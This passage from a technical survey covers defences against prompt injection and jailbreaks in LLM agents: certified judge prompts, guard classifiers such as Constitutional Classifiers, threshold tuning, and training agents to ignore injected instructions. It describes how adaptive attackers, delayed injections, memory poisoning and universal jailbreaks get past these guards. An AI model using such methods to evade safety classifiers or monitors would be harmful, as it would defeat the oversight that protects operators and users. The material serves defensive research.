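The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the missed-attack rate *q* at which a judge would have only a small probability β of missing *k* or fewer attacks out of *m*. If the true rate were higher than *q*, so good a result would be even less likely. When the judge misses nothing, the bound has a simple form. A judge with missed-attack rate *q* catches all *m* attacks with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*, and setting this equal to β gives

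*q* = 1 − β^(1/*m*).

Testing more prompts raises the chance that one passes by luck. If 20 candidates were all slightly worse than the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall failure level δ by the number of candidates, so each is tested at β = δ/20. The error probabilities then add up to at most δ, even if the candidates tend to fail on the same attacks.

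With an overall failure level of 5%, each of the 20 prompts is tested at 0.25%. To certify a missed-attack rate under 5%, a prompt that misses nothing must be tested on at least 117 attacks, the smallest number *m* for which 0.95^*m* ≤ 0.0025. Certifying a rate under 1% takes 597. A single prompt chosen in advance would need only 59 and 299, respectively. One miss raises the requirement for the 5% limit from 117 attacks to 161. An operator with a few dozen recorded attacks therefore can't certify a low rate, even if the prompt catches all of them.

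CPS also gives a loose guarantee about harmless text. With 20 candidates and the 897 harmless certification examples in the largest dataset, the chosen prompt is guaranteed to be within about 12 percentage points of the best certified candidate, allowing a further 10% chance of error.

### CRISP: search with rationed feedback

CPS can only choose among the prompts it has already written. Revising those prompts based on which certification attacks got through would fit them to those attacks, so good scores on the same attacks would no longer be evidence about new ones. CRISP (Constrained Risk-Calibrated Iterative System-Prompt Optimization) lets the search use the certification attacks only through a program that gives restricted answers.

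In each round, CRISP has a language model rewrite up to two prompts. One is the certified prompt that allows the most harmless training examples, which the model revises to allow some harmless examples the prompt wrongly blocked. The other is the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, which the model revises to block some of the attacks the prompt missed. The model sees up to six training examples for each rewrite. Each new prompt then goes through a procedure called Guess-and-Check.

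- **Guess.** The program calculates the upper bound from the training attacks. If it exceeds α, the prompt fails, and the program never consults the protected attacks.
- **Check.** Otherwise the program calculates the same bound from the protected attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the program releases the training bound, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
- **Round.** If the check fails, the program releases a rounded version of the protected missed-attack rate plus a safety margin, and records a failure.

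Every check uses up some of the permitted error. After *i* checks and *f* failures, the next test runs at the level

β = δ × *c*_*i* × *c*_*f* / ν, where *c*_*j* = 6 / (π²(*j* + 1)²).

The *c* values add up to 1 over all *j*, and ν accounts for the different sequences of answers that could have led here. With δ at 10% and no failures, the first check runs at 3.7%, the second at 0.9% and the tenth at 0.04%, compared with 0.5% for every candidate in CPS. CRISP is therefore more lenient than CPS for the first two checks and stricter from the third onward. The search stops when the program can no longer round its answer safely.

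The guarantee still holds because the search gets so little information from the protected set. Once the training examples and the rewriting model's random choices are fixed, each new prompt depends only on the answers so far. In principle, someone could therefore list every prompt the search might submit, for every possible sequence of answers, before opening the protected set. The protected attacks only determine which prompts on that list the search submits. Jawad and colleagues prove that the levels β over the whole list add up to at most δ, so the probability of certifying any prompt that breaks the limit is also at most δ. The harmless certification examples remain unused until the final choice.

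The training set must also be reasonably large. One dataset supplied only 58 training attacks. At a 10% limit and a 10% failure level, even a prompt that caught all 58 would fail the guess stage after four checks.

### Results on four datasets

Two of the four datasets test for prompt injection. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in outside documents and supplied 903 certification attacks. Deepset contains direct injections and jailbreaks and supplied 149. In the other two datasets, the judge screens an assistant's replies for leaks, of a confidential system prompt in one (140 certification attacks) and of private information in the other (889). GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the prompts and served as a judge on all four datasets. GPT-4o-mini was a second judge on the injection datasets.

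The table shows results on the held-out injection tests at a failure level of 10%. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks missed, then the percentage of harmless texts allowed. Every method started from the seed, a short hand-written prompt. GEPA, ProTeGi and MIPROv2 are prompt optimizers that maximize average accuracy with no limit on missed attacks.

| Prompt | BIPIA, GPT-4o-mini | BIPIA, GPT-5.4-mini | Deepset, GPT-4o-mini | Deepset, GPT-5.4-mini |
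|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60 / 90 | 38 / 93 | 29 / 92 | 35 / 97 |
| GEPA | 33 / 90 | 40 / 95 | 16 / 95 | 15 / 100 |
| ProTeGi | 19 / 80 | 15 / 78 | 7 / 95 | 11 / 99 |
| MIPROv2 | 37 / 88 | 21 / 88 | 29 / 97 | 24 / 99 |
| CPS, 10% limit | 6 / 84 | none | none | none |
| CRISP, 10% limit | 2 / 58 | 1 / 78 | 2 / 83 | 4 / 94 |
| CPS, 20% limit | 12 / 86 | none | 5 / 97 | 9 / 99 |
| CRISP, 20% limit | 11 / 86 | 14 / 85 | 13 / 95 | 5 / 99 |
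| CPS, 30% limit | 25 / 88 | 17 / 86 | 16 / 96 | 15 / 100 |
| CRISP, 30% limit | 20 / 86 | 18 / 89 | 11 / 96 | 9 / 100 |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. CPS certified no prompt in four of the 12 settings, while CRISP certified at least one in every setting. Small samples partly explain CPS's failures. With 149 attacks, CPS can certify a candidate at the 10% limit only if the candidate misses at most five attacks (3.4%). BIPIA has six times as many attacks, so CPS probably failed there with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge because the candidates missed too many attacks. A full GEPA run with that judge produced a prompt that missed 40% of attacks, slightly more than the seed prompt did.

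CRISP's extra certificates can lead to more harmless documents being blocked. At the 10% limit on BIPIA with GPT-4o-mini, its prompt blocked 42% of them, whereas the CPS prompt blocked 16% and also met the limit. At the 20% limit with the same judge and dataset, both methods missed fewer attacks and blocked less harmless text than ProTeGi. They also missed fewer attacks than PIGuard, a trained guard that missed 15%, and allowed the same share of harmless documents (86%). The comparison with the other optimizers is not quite even, though, because CPS and CRISP chose their final prompts using the certification set, which has three times as many labeled examples as the training set the other optimizers used.

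On the two datasets of assistant replies, the researchers tested only a 30% limit on missed violations. The certified prompts met the limit but did not clearly beat the others. CPS missed 21% of system prompt leaks and ProTeGi missed 15%, while both allowed 78% of harmless replies.

One split of the data can't show how often a certificate fails, so the researchers split BIPIA 50 times and reran CRISP on each split with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the missed-attack rate limited to 20%, CRISP certified a prompt 49 times, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on test data. With a 30% limit, all 50 prompts stayed within it. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits. An operator who chooses a 20% limit will therefore tend to get a stricter judge than they asked for, and more false alarms.

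The search needs few rewrites. In one BIPIA run at the 20% limit, CRISP had found its final prompt within ten rounds and 19 rewrites, and 30 more rounds did not improve on it. Most of the work is running the judge. A 20-round search on BIPIA has 40 candidates, and the judge must try each on 600 training examples and possibly on 903 protected attacks. The final comparison on harmless text brings the total to as many as 79,000 short calls. CPS needs up to 36,000 calls for certification, on top of 20 GEPA runs.

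### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate assumes that future attacks are independent draws from the same source as the certification attacks, and that the judge stays the same. A new model version therefore needs a new certificate, even if the prompt is unchanged.

A change in the kind of attack alone can break the first assumption. Biswas read a score from the 7-billion-parameter judge and set the cutoff to block 1% of Deepset's harmless prompts, which left 31% of Deepset's attacks undetected. A 95% certificate calculated from those attacks would have put the missed-attack rate below 40%. On BIPIA injections that tell a model to encode, translate or otherwise alter its output, the same judge and cutoff missed 80.5%. The scores still separated these injections from harmless documents fairly well, with a random injection scoring higher than a random harmless document 91% of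 the time. A lower cutoff would have caught many more injections, but the operator would have needed examples of the new attacks to choose it.

PromptArmor also missed many memory-poisoning attacks, which plant the false notes described in the previous section. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), PromptArmor with a 70-billion-parameter judge caught 68% of these attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and a version adapted to them caught 62%. The paper attributes the misses to planted text that looks like legitimate content.

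The certificate limits the share of attacks that get through, but it does not limit the share of attackers who eventually succeed. If a judge misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Jawad and colleagues gave an attacker up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At least one version got past the GEPA prompt for 80% of the attacks, but past CRISP's 10%-limit prompt for no more than 7%. In the main test, however, CRISP's prompt at that limit also blocked 42% of harmless documents. The altered versions came from the same bank for every defense, so the attacker did not adapt to the defense being tested.

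The certificate assumes that attacks are drawn from the certified population. An adaptive attacker deliberately violates this assumption by revising a message until it passes. This search can find the few attacks that the judge misses, which a certificate for a 1% missed-attack rate allows to exist. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't extend to this attacker.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with an adaptive attack, in which a program searched for attack templates that would work across many tasks, and reported an attack success rate of 0.3%. But the templates the program found were weak even against an undefended agent, where they succeeded in only 37% of cases, compared with 70% for templates developed with no defense present.

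While comparing PromptArmor with their own defense, He and colleagues tested it on 61 randomly drawn AgentDojo cases. None of the fixed attacks succeeded in any of them, which by the formula above would support a 95% certificate that the ASR was below 5%. They also tested an adaptive attacker that tailored its text to each case, and could make up to 200 attempts and see how the defense responded. It succeeded in 18 of the 61 cases when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 25 when the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

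## Training a separate guard model

A judge's prompt has room for only so many rules and examples, whereas a guard model can be fine-tuned on tens of thousands of labeled examples and can be much smaller than a general-purpose judge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in the same role. Guards fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more jailbreaks than three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. None of the three prompts came from an automated search, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a search would have narrowed the gap.

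### Policy and examples

Training starts with a written policy, because whoever labels the examples has to know what counts as an attack. For the calendar assistant, the policy might forbid text in an email that tries to direct the assistant, but permit text that asks the worker to do something, such as confirm a time by reply. Sharma and colleagues describe the permitted half of the policy as essential for limiting needless refusals.

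Most operators have too few real attacks to train on, so they generate more. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues began with expert-written examples for each category of risk, including borderline cases. They then used a language model to propose related concepts, place them in realistic requests and vary the style.

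Machine-written examples often carry the wrong label, since a model asked for a harmful request may produce a harmless one. To choose examples for further training, Ilin and colleagues first trained a small model and ranked the data by how badly it did on each example. They discarded the worst 20% as probable errors and kept the remaining examples that were harder than average. The 20% cutoff was a rule of thumb, and it could also remove real but unusual attacks. They also tried rewarding a generator for text that the guard misjudged, but it began producing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa, which made the labels wrong without making the attacks any subtler.

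### Encoders, generative guards and policy readers

An encoder detector reads a text and estimates the probability that it is an attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these detectors, neither of which gives a reason for its score. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is nominally an 86-million-parameter model, but has 279 million parameters when its vocabulary table is included. It took about 31 milliseconds per document on an Apple M4 Max chip. PIGuard has 184 million parameters and took 43 milliseconds. Its designers tried to stop it from flagging harmless text merely for containing words common in attacks.

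A generative guard writes its verdict as text. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, receives a conversation with a list of harm categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe", adding the codes of any categories violated. This lets the operator treat weapons and self-harm differently, for example. But the categories describe harmful content, and none of the original ones covers a planted request to forward a calendar. Some newer guards reason before giving a verdict. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. It writes the strongest innocent reading of a request, then the strongest harmful reading, compares them, and returns a label with the phrases that justify it, all of which takes time.

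OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, takes the operator's policy along with each text and returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI trained it to apply written policies in general, so an operator can change what it blocks by editing the policy. This makes it partly a guard model and partly a prompted judge, and the search methods in the previous section could be used to improve the policy. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better on a complex risk.

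The evidence on whether larger guard models work better is mixed. Ilin and colleagues found that a 300-million-parameter model slightly outperformed a 7-billion-parameter one from a different family. Sharma and colleagues isolated the effect of size better by comparing five sizes of one model family trained on the same data, and found that the larger guards caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

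### What training minimizes

Let *y* be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text, and let *p* be the guard's estimated probability of an attack. The cross-entropy loss on one example is

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. An attack that the guard scores at 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that it scores at 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The slope of the loss with respect to the guard's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is *p* − *y*, so the slope is nine times as steep for the second attack. A missed attack and an equally confident false alarm have the same loss, even if one does more harm to the operator.

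A generative guard is trained on a loss averaged equally over every token in its answer. If a reasoning guard writes 300 tokens and the label is one of them, the label gets 1/300 of the weight. Islam and colleagues therefore average the loss separately over the reasoning, the label, the quoted evidence and the formatting, then add the four averages using weights they choose.

### Setting the threshold

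The harness blocks a text when the guard's score passes a threshold. There is no special reason to set that threshold at 0.5. For example, a guard trained on a set in which half the examples were attacks might give an email a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 that it is an attack. If only one email in 1,000 in the real mailbox is an attack, those odds have to be multiplied by 1/999, which gives about a 9% chance that this email is an attack.

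Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2, as Meta released it, on "explosive prompts", their term for injections written to take effect only after a later event, such as the user thanking the assistant. The test set had 1,870 documents containing an explosive prompt and 3,998 harmless documents.

| Threshold | Missed-attack rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 83.5% | 0.08% |
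| Set for 1% false positives | 47.3% | 1.0% |
| Set to miss nothing | 0% | 46.0% |

At these rates, in a set of 100,000 documents that includes 100 attacks, going from the default to the 1% setting stops about 36 more attacks and blocks about 920 more harmless documents, or 25 for each additional attack stopped. Stopping the remaining 47 attacks means blocking another 45,000 harmless documents, or about 950 per attack. An operator whose agent can transfer money might accept the first tradeoff, but hardly anyone could run an agent under the second.

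Developers who use two guards have to choose their thresholds together. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output guards and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. One limit was that the refusal rate on multi-turn chatbot conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

A threshold that worked in testing can fail on documents of a different length. Some detectors score a long text in overlapping windows and use the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of windows, as it does with the number of tool results in a long task. Szczepaniak and colleagues split a 2,000-word document into 402 windows. If errors are independent, a 1% false positive rate per window would flag 98% of such documents, and flagging only 5% would require a rate of about 0.013% per window.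 Their own small detector, DeFuse, works this way. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 6% of harmless 20-word texts, 31% of 100-word texts and every 2,000-word text. A threshold set for 5% false positives on emails flagged 84% of full-length government reports, so short and long documents need separate thresholds.

### Placing the guard

A guard on the user's input can stop a jailbreak before the agent starts work, but it doesn't check an email that the agent opens afterward. Catching an injection early requires checking tool results before the agent reads them, and tool results often look different from ordinary documents. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 40.5% of delayed injections in documents but only 1.2% of the malicious tool results in AgentDojo, where the text is wrapped in structured data.

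A guard on outputs looks for harmful content or leaked secrets, and the harness must act as soon as the guard flags something. During testing of an early Constitutional Classifiers system, one apparent break turned out to be a harness error that let through up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged the reply. A guard on actions examines each proposed tool call and needs the user's request as input to check that the user asked for the action.

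### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They generated training data from a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A model without refusal training wrote requests and replies for every category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generated further attacks automatically. They also included harmless text from other sources, which helped to limit false positives. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate a new training set. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the reply as the protected model writes it and cuts it off if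 the score passes a threshold.

The best-known results come from two versions. About 183 active human red teamers, people paid to break the system, spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking one of them, a prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the jailbreaks they reported got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

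A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These results come from automated tests, since the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier prototype.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, also reports a public challenge on chemical weapons in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over one week. The system held for five days, and then four participants got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

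### The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced some of the remaining weaknesses to the separation of the two guards. A reply in code words can look harmless when a guard checks it without the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags go to the stronger classifier instead of being refused outright.

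In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the protected model has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe must score a reply before it is complete, although the training label describes the whole exchange. A harmful reply and a safe one may open with the same harmless sentence, and ordinary cross-entropy would push the score for that sentence toward 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw score over 16 tokens to get *z*, then weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(*z*). The loss therefore gives little weight to low-scoring openings and heavy weight to confident false alarms.

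The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement. According to *Exstill* (2026), its probe sends about 8% of traffic to the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination beats Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Added compute is relative to the separate guards.

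| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added compute | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The paper also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is just under a third when compared with the separate guards in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

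The gain in robustness is less certain. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the rate for the separate guards, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of queries. If discoveries are independent, there was still about a 12% chance that they would find one or none in a system no more robust than the separate guards. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

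UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's deployed classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the same attack got 92–100% of its queries past the deployed exchange classifier on three Claude models and reduced the models' capability by less than 5%. Anthropic has also automated its own red teaming. Its goal was an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks in these guards as all its bug-bounty participants together, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks that goal as completed in October 2026.

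Anthropic has continued to retrain and add to its guards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic released a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless coding requests.

A newer layer uses the model itself instead of a separate guard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each reply for Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. At a 1% false-positive rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

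### Teaching detectors about delayed injections

Prompt Guard 2 missed most delayed injections at its default threshold, perhaps because it had been trained on few or none. To test this, Szczepaniak and colleagues trained it on delayed injections. They assembled 10,000 attacks, wrote each in a delayed and an immediate form, and hid each version in the middle of a harmless document, such as an email, a Wikipedia article or a chatbot request. They added about as many unaltered documents to serve as harmless examples. In an earlier attempt, they had used the attack sentences alone. These were about 20 words long, while the harmless documents were about 120, so a detector could score well just by measuring length.

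The guard model was trained on 31,998 documents and tested on 8,002, with a threshold of 0.5. An epoch is one pass through the training data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Prompt Guard 2 | Missed-attack rate | False-positive rate, all documents | False-positive rate, Wikipedia only | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 86.4% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.240 |
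| After epoch 1 | 12.4% | 0.05% | 0% | 0.934 |
| After epoch 2 | 9.3% | 2.6% | 31.1% | 0.938 |
| After epoch 3 | 7.1% | 4.7% | 47.2% | 0.941 |

The detector made nearly all its gains in the first epoch. Over the next two, it learned to associate Wikipedia's style with attacks, and it ended up flagging almost half of the harmless Wikipedia articles. The overall false positive rate didn't reveal this problem because the rate on every other kind of document stayed at or below 3%. The version with the highest F1 was therefore the worst one for an agent that reads Wikipedia.

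The version from epoch 1 isn't a good choice for that agent either. It raised no false alarms on Wikipedia articles, but it caught only 33% of the delayed injections hidden in them and 25% of the immediate ones. The overall missed-attack rates also look somewhat better than they should, because every immediate attack in the test reused wording from the training data. Szczepaniak and colleagues removed such overlaps from the delayed attacks and found that training raised the share of the remaining ones caught, at a 1% false-positive rate, from 52.7% to 87.8%.

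PIGuard learned the same shortcut and flagged 39% of harmless Wikipedia articles. PIShield is a linear probe with 4,097 trainable parameters that reads the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It flagged 0.3% of the harmless articles and caught every attack contained in Wikipedia articles. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from retraining a whole encoder rather than from the data. But PIShield also uses a far larger model than PIGuard, which may account for part of the difference.

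The researchers then applied the detectors to recorded AgentDojo runs, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and thresholds set for about 1% false positives. Without a guard, 34.3% of delayed injections succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 lowered this to 22.7% as released and 7.5% after training, while PIGuard lowered it to 31.7% and then 8.1%. PIShield did best as released (9.7%) but let 29.2% succeed after retraining, probably because the researchers had fitted it to shorter texts than the agent receives. DeFuse was trained on such attacks from the start, and its result depended almost entirely on the threshold, with 25.8% of injections succeeding at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 3.0% at 5%.

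Szczepaniak and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged any text in the recorded run. They did not rerun the agent with blocking switched on, so the experiment does not show how many of the users' tasks the trained guards would have interrupted.

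## Training the agent itself to ignore injected instructions

Even a retrained guard misses some injections, and the agent may obey them. Developers can reduce this risk by training the agent's own model to ignore instructions in emails, web pages and other outside content. Most of the open research on this comes from overlapping teams around Sizhe Chen and David Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley, so researchers who report that a new method beats an old one often designed both.

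### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, which separate the worker's request from the venue's email. Ordinary program code, called the front end, puts the request in an instruction channel and the email in a data channel, each starting with a reserved marker. The code must also keep working copies of those markers out of the email, because an attacker could use them to close the data channel and open a new instruction.

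An untrained model may still obey text in the data channel, so StruQ fine-tunes it on instructions with accompanying data. Half the examples are clean, which helps the model stay useful when there is no attack. The other half have an extra instruction planted in the data. The target answer always responds to the trusted instruction alone. Training minimizes −log P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the full query and *y* is the target answer.

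This protection depends on where the harness puts the email. If a developer's code pastes it into the user's message, the planted instruction has the user's authority, and the model hasn't been trained to ignore it.

### Preference training

StruQ's loss raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. *SecAlign* (2024) trains on both, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for teaching a model to prefer one response to another. Let *x* be a query with a planted instruction, *w* the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one. P is the probability under the model in training, and R is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

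*L* = −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)) and

*m* = β[log P(*w* | *x*) − log R(*w* | *x*)] − β[log P(*l* | *x*) − log R(*l* | *x*)].

The margin *m* grows when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was originally, or the rejected answer less likely. The comparison with the frozen copy helps keep the model close to its original behavior, which makes it less likely to lose abilities. The constant β, often 0.1, controls the strength of this effect.

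*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data. The data contains the word "omelette", followed by an injected question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is a short history of yoga.

As an invented example, suppose the original model, given this contaminated query, assigns the recipe a log-probability of −80 and the history −50, so it is far more likely to answer the attacker's question. At the start of training, P and R are equal, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the recipe to −60 and lowers the history to −90. The margin is now 0.1 × (20 + 40) = 6 and the loss is about 0.002. The pair now has almost no effect on the weights, because the slope of the loss is proportional to σ(−*m*), which has dropped from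 0.5 to 0.002.

### How SecAlign damaged agents

The SecAlign paper reported little loss of usefulness but did not test the method widely on agents. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues did, the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows the system prompt. One such model returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

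Meta-SecAlign puts the injection at the beginning of the data in 45% of training examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the injection imitates a finished exchange followed by a new request, so it has to come at the end. The earlier SecAlign took its answers from an old dataset written by text-davinci-003, a retired OpenAI model, so training partly taught the newer model to imitate an older one. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model writes the preferred answer by responding to the clean query and the rejected answer by responding to the planted question alone. It never sees the two together at this stage, so it doesn't need to be able to resist injections.

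The table shows how each change affected Llama 3.3 70B. SEP is a set of about 9,000 text tasks, each with its own planted instruction.

| Training data | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | SEP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Own answers, injection always last | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| text-davinci-003 answers, varied position | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 answers, varied position | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
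| Own answers, varied position | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

Training the model on answers from GPT-5, the better writer, made it less secure than training it on its own answers did. The designers' explanation is that using another model's answers diverts training from resisting attacks to matching that model's style.

The rise in utility from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this model. Before training, it often failed to produce a valid tool call or got stuck repeating one, and the training happened to fix both problems. Utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 56.7% to 54.6% on Llama 4 Scout, so a drop of about two points is more typical.

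In one test, the defended model was better than the undefended model at rephrasing a list of commands, even though it was trained to ignore instructions in data. It rephrased 78.9% of the sentences correctly, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

None of these methods stops a jailbreak, because the attacker there is the user, who writes in the trusted channel. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, defend against jailbreaks by training the model's internal activity instead of its answers. On harmful material, one loss pushes that activity away from what the original model produced, so a harmful reply turns into nonsense as the model writes it. On harmless material, a second loss keeps the activity close to the original. Because the training targets the harmful reply, it doesn't have to anticipate how a user will phrase the request. The approach suits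 injections less well, since they often request ordinary actions.

### Training against an attacker that keeps searching

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign all train on simple injections prepared in advance. *SecAlign* suggested tailoring the injections to the model at every training step, but this takes a lot of computation because each step requires a new attack. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) made it practical for a small model by running many attacks in parallel. For each training example, their program does the following.

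1. An attacking language model proposes eight versions of the planted instruction.
2. The current version of the model in training responds to all eight.
3. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the planted instruction, and suggests improvements.
4. The attacking model revises its best attempt, and the cycle repeats 30 times.
5. The model trains on the strongest of the 240 attempts.

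With 19,157 examples, that comes to about 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips.

SecPO also changes the loss. In DPO, R is the original model's probability given the contaminated query, which the original model handles insecurely. SecPO measures R on the clean query, with the injection removed, because an ideal defended model would respond to the contaminated query as the original model responds to the clean one.

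In the omelette example, suppose the original model gives the recipe a log-probability of −55 on the clean query and the history of yoga −200, because the query doesn't ask about yoga. The partly trained model, at −60 and −90, had a margin of 6 under DPO. Under SecPO, its margin is 0.1 × [(−60 + 55) − (−90 + 200)] = −11.5, so the loss is 11.5 and the pair keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength. The margin would reach 6 if the recipe rose to −55 and the history fell to −260. In actual training runs on the same data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

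The next table compares attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B. In the "Genetic" attack from Nasr and colleagues, a language model evolves a population of injections. TAP searches a tree of injections. PISmith trains a separate attacking model against each defended model. DTaP is a benchmark of 1,998 agent tasks with fixed but strong injections. The researchers ran 1,838 of the tasks.

| Test | Attempts per case | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with searched attacks |
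|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 6 | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, Genetic | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, TAP | 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, PISmith | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 1 | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Genetic | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The two defenses perform almost equally well on the fixed SEP attacks. Against attackers who keep trying, Meta-SecAlign is barely better than no defense, which outside researchers had also found. The newer method stops most of these attacks. Of its two changes, training on injections found by search cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks, and replacing DPO with the SecPO loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

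The Qwen model in this table trained on injections saved from the run on the much smaller Llama model, rather than against an attacker of its own. The strength of the training attacks therefore mattered more here than whether they were made for this particular model. The training set contained only single questions with accompanying data and no agent tasks, yet the resistance carried over to tool use. Training took seven hours on eight H200 chips. Utility rose from 89.7% to 90.7% on AgentDojo and stayed at 71.7% on AgentDyn. The AgentDyn result is reassuring because that benchmark often requires the agent to change its next step based on outside content.

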